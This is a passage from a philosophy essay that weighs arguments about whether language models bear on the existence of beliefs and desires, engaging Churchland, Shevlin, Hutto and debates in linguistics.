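3. If models can give reasons without beliefs and desires, then beliefs and desires play no part when people give reasons.
4. So beliefs and desires are idle in people too, and there is no need to suppose that people have them.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is doubtful because two systems can do the same thing in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying the 1, but this doesn't show that schoolchildren never carry it. Even if step 3 were true, it wouldn't fully justify step 4, because people cite beliefs and desires mainly to explain what somebody did, such as leaving a party, rather than what she said about it afterwards.

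The eliminativist could try to close this gap with agents, which do more than talk. If an agent with no beliefs or desires could plan a trip, book it, and change the booking when the weather turned bad, then perhaps people don't need beliefs and desires to do so either. But the more an agent behaves like a person, the harder step 2 is to defend. On a shallow theory, an agent that did all this would have beliefs and desires. The *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* result already counts against step 2 for anyone who holds such a theory.

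Someone with a deep theory can still accept step 2 by saying that the agent lacks the right kind of internal states. But people might have those states and use them. To find out, researchers would have to study people. They could check whether changing one of a person's beliefs alters her predictions, explanations and actions together, and whether a single change in her brain accounts for all three. If the three turned out to depend on separate things, the eliminativist would have a real argument, but it would no longer rely on language models.

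The argument does support a more limited conclusion, that giving a good reason doesn't require having acted on it. Models can produce fluent reasons that had nothing to do with their answers, and so can people who defend a choice they never made.

Paul Churchland worked out his views in terms of artificial neural networks because he took them to be the best available model of the brain, according to the Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026). A follower of his could point out that a network stores what it has learned across a vast number of shared settings, so no separate part of it is the belief that planes can fly. The follower might then say that if brains are like this, people don't have separate beliefs either.

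This argument is better than one based on what models say, but it counts only against the idea that each belief is a separate item in the brain. The modest account of reasons that would suit Hutto best doesn't require such items. Besides, in the experiments on Anna's cup, models stored what they had just read about her belief in a fairly small part of their activations, so some information is easy to single out even in a network.

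Some AI agents store their observations and plans as ordinary sentences and consult them before acting. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it is hard to deny such agents beliefs and desires even on Jerry Fodor's theory, which requires sentence-like internal states. If that is right, the theory could be true of some machines and false of people, an odd possibility that Churchland's argument didn't address.

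### Is there nothing to eliminate?

A defender of folk psychology could draw the opposite lesson from language models:

1. People attribute beliefs to chatbots, and chatbots attribute beliefs to people, without relying on any account of what goes on inside the other.
2. So talk about beliefs doesn't describe internal states.
3. If it doesn't describe internal states, no discovery about them could show that it is false.
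4. So there is nothing for science to eliminate.

The argument depends mostly on the step from 1 to 2, which is weak as it stands. People talked about gold for thousands of years without relying on any account of atoms. They still said something false when they called pyrite gold, because a lump without the right internal makeup isn't gold. Whether someone has a belief could also depend on internal makeup, even though nobody looks inside a friend's head before saying what he thinks.

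Shevlin's distinction between deep and shallow concepts suggests how to find out whether models that give reasons have beliefs. Some people report having no mental images, yet do well on tasks that others solve by picturing an object and rotating it. We say that they manage without images, not that they have images of another kind. Our concept of a mental image is therefore fairly deep, since whether it applies depends on how the person does the task. Shevlin thinks that belief is a shallower concept. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) agrees that the way people talk about models is evidence of what words like "belief" mean, but holds that other considerations can outweigh it.

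The claims people would take back after learning how a system works are therefore more informative than the claims they make beforehand. Researchers could let people talk to a chatbot and ask them what it believes, wants and feels. They could then tell some people that it keeps track of what each person in a story has seen, and others that it looks up stored replies to stored questions. If people withdrew "it feels sad" but not "it thinks David is in the garage", whichever explanation they heard, that would support step 2 for belief. If they withdrew both on hearing about the stored replies, that would count against step 2.

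Existing surveys don't settle this. In one, about a third of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries said they had at some point believed a chatbot was conscious or sentient. But being conscious is different from having beliefs, and some people who say a chatbot "thinks" something may mean it no more literally than when they say the same of a character in a novel.

Even if step 2 is right, step 4 doesn't follow. A shallow belief is still a pattern in what someone says and does, and a particular person or model may not show that pattern. Researchers found this with early language models, concluding from their behaviour that belief wasn't a very useful description of them. They didn't need to discover anything about the models' internals. Behaviour could also count against the beliefs people attribute to one another, although the everyday success of these attributions makes it very unlikely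 that most are wrong.

A shallow account also has a drawback. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that treating whatever we can interpret as having mental states attributes too many of them to machines. Dennett credits even a thermostat with a very simple belief. If beliefs are this easy to have, defending their existence against Churchland achieves little. A defender of folk psychology would want to show that people have something thermostats lack, and Shevlin's dimensions may be a start.

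### Do borrowed skills tell us anything about people?

A third argument is meant to keep models out of the dispute altogether:

1. Language models learned to give reasons from text that people wrote.
2. If a system has borrowed a skill from people, the fact that it has the skill is no evidence about people.
3. So the models' skill at giving reasons is no evidence about people, and can't help to show whether they have beliefs.

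If this argument works, it blocks the inference from what models can do to the conclusion that people's beliefs are idle. It wouldn't answer Churchland's original case against beliefs, because that case doesn't rely on language models.

Almost everyone can accept step 1, so the dispute is about step 2. Birhane and McGann say we shouldn't expect the output of language models to teach us about human language any more than an Airbus teaches us about how hummingbirds fly. But an Airbus does show that flight is possible without flapping. Similarly, models can refute claims that something is impossible to learn from text, although they can't show that children learn it that way.

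We can also learn about people from what models have borrowed from them. Durt and colleagues, who deny that models understand anything, conclude that the models' success shows how much of human language use follows patterns. So step 2 is too strong as it stands, even if the enactivists are right about models.

Linguists are having a similar dispute. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) calls the three main positions insulationism, eliminativism and conciliationism. Eliminativism in this sense includes Steven Piantadosi's claim that language models undermine central assumptions of Noam Chomsky's theory of language, and is unrelated to the view that beliefs don't exist. Conciliationists use models as tools for testing ideas about people, for example by controlling exactly what a model learns from.

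A model can teach us more about people if the same things are easy and hard for both. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues found that small models learned several artificial languages with unnatural rules less well than English. This counts against critics who say that models learn such languages as easily as real ones, while human infants struggle with them. Researchers could also compare how models and children learn to give reasons. If both made similar mistakes and improved after similar help, models would be better evidence about children.

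The argument does hold for one kind of evidence, a model's remarks about its own mental states. People constantly write about what they believe and feel, so a model would learn to say "I believe" and "I feel" whether or not it had any beliefs or feelings. Shevlin concludes that such remarks give little reason to think a model has the mental states it describes. Developers could test this by removing all talk of beliefs and desires from a model's training text. If the model still found a way to say that it had been mistaken about something, it could not simply have copied the idea from people. Removing all such talk from trillions of words would be very difficult, however, because people say what they think and want in almost everything they write.
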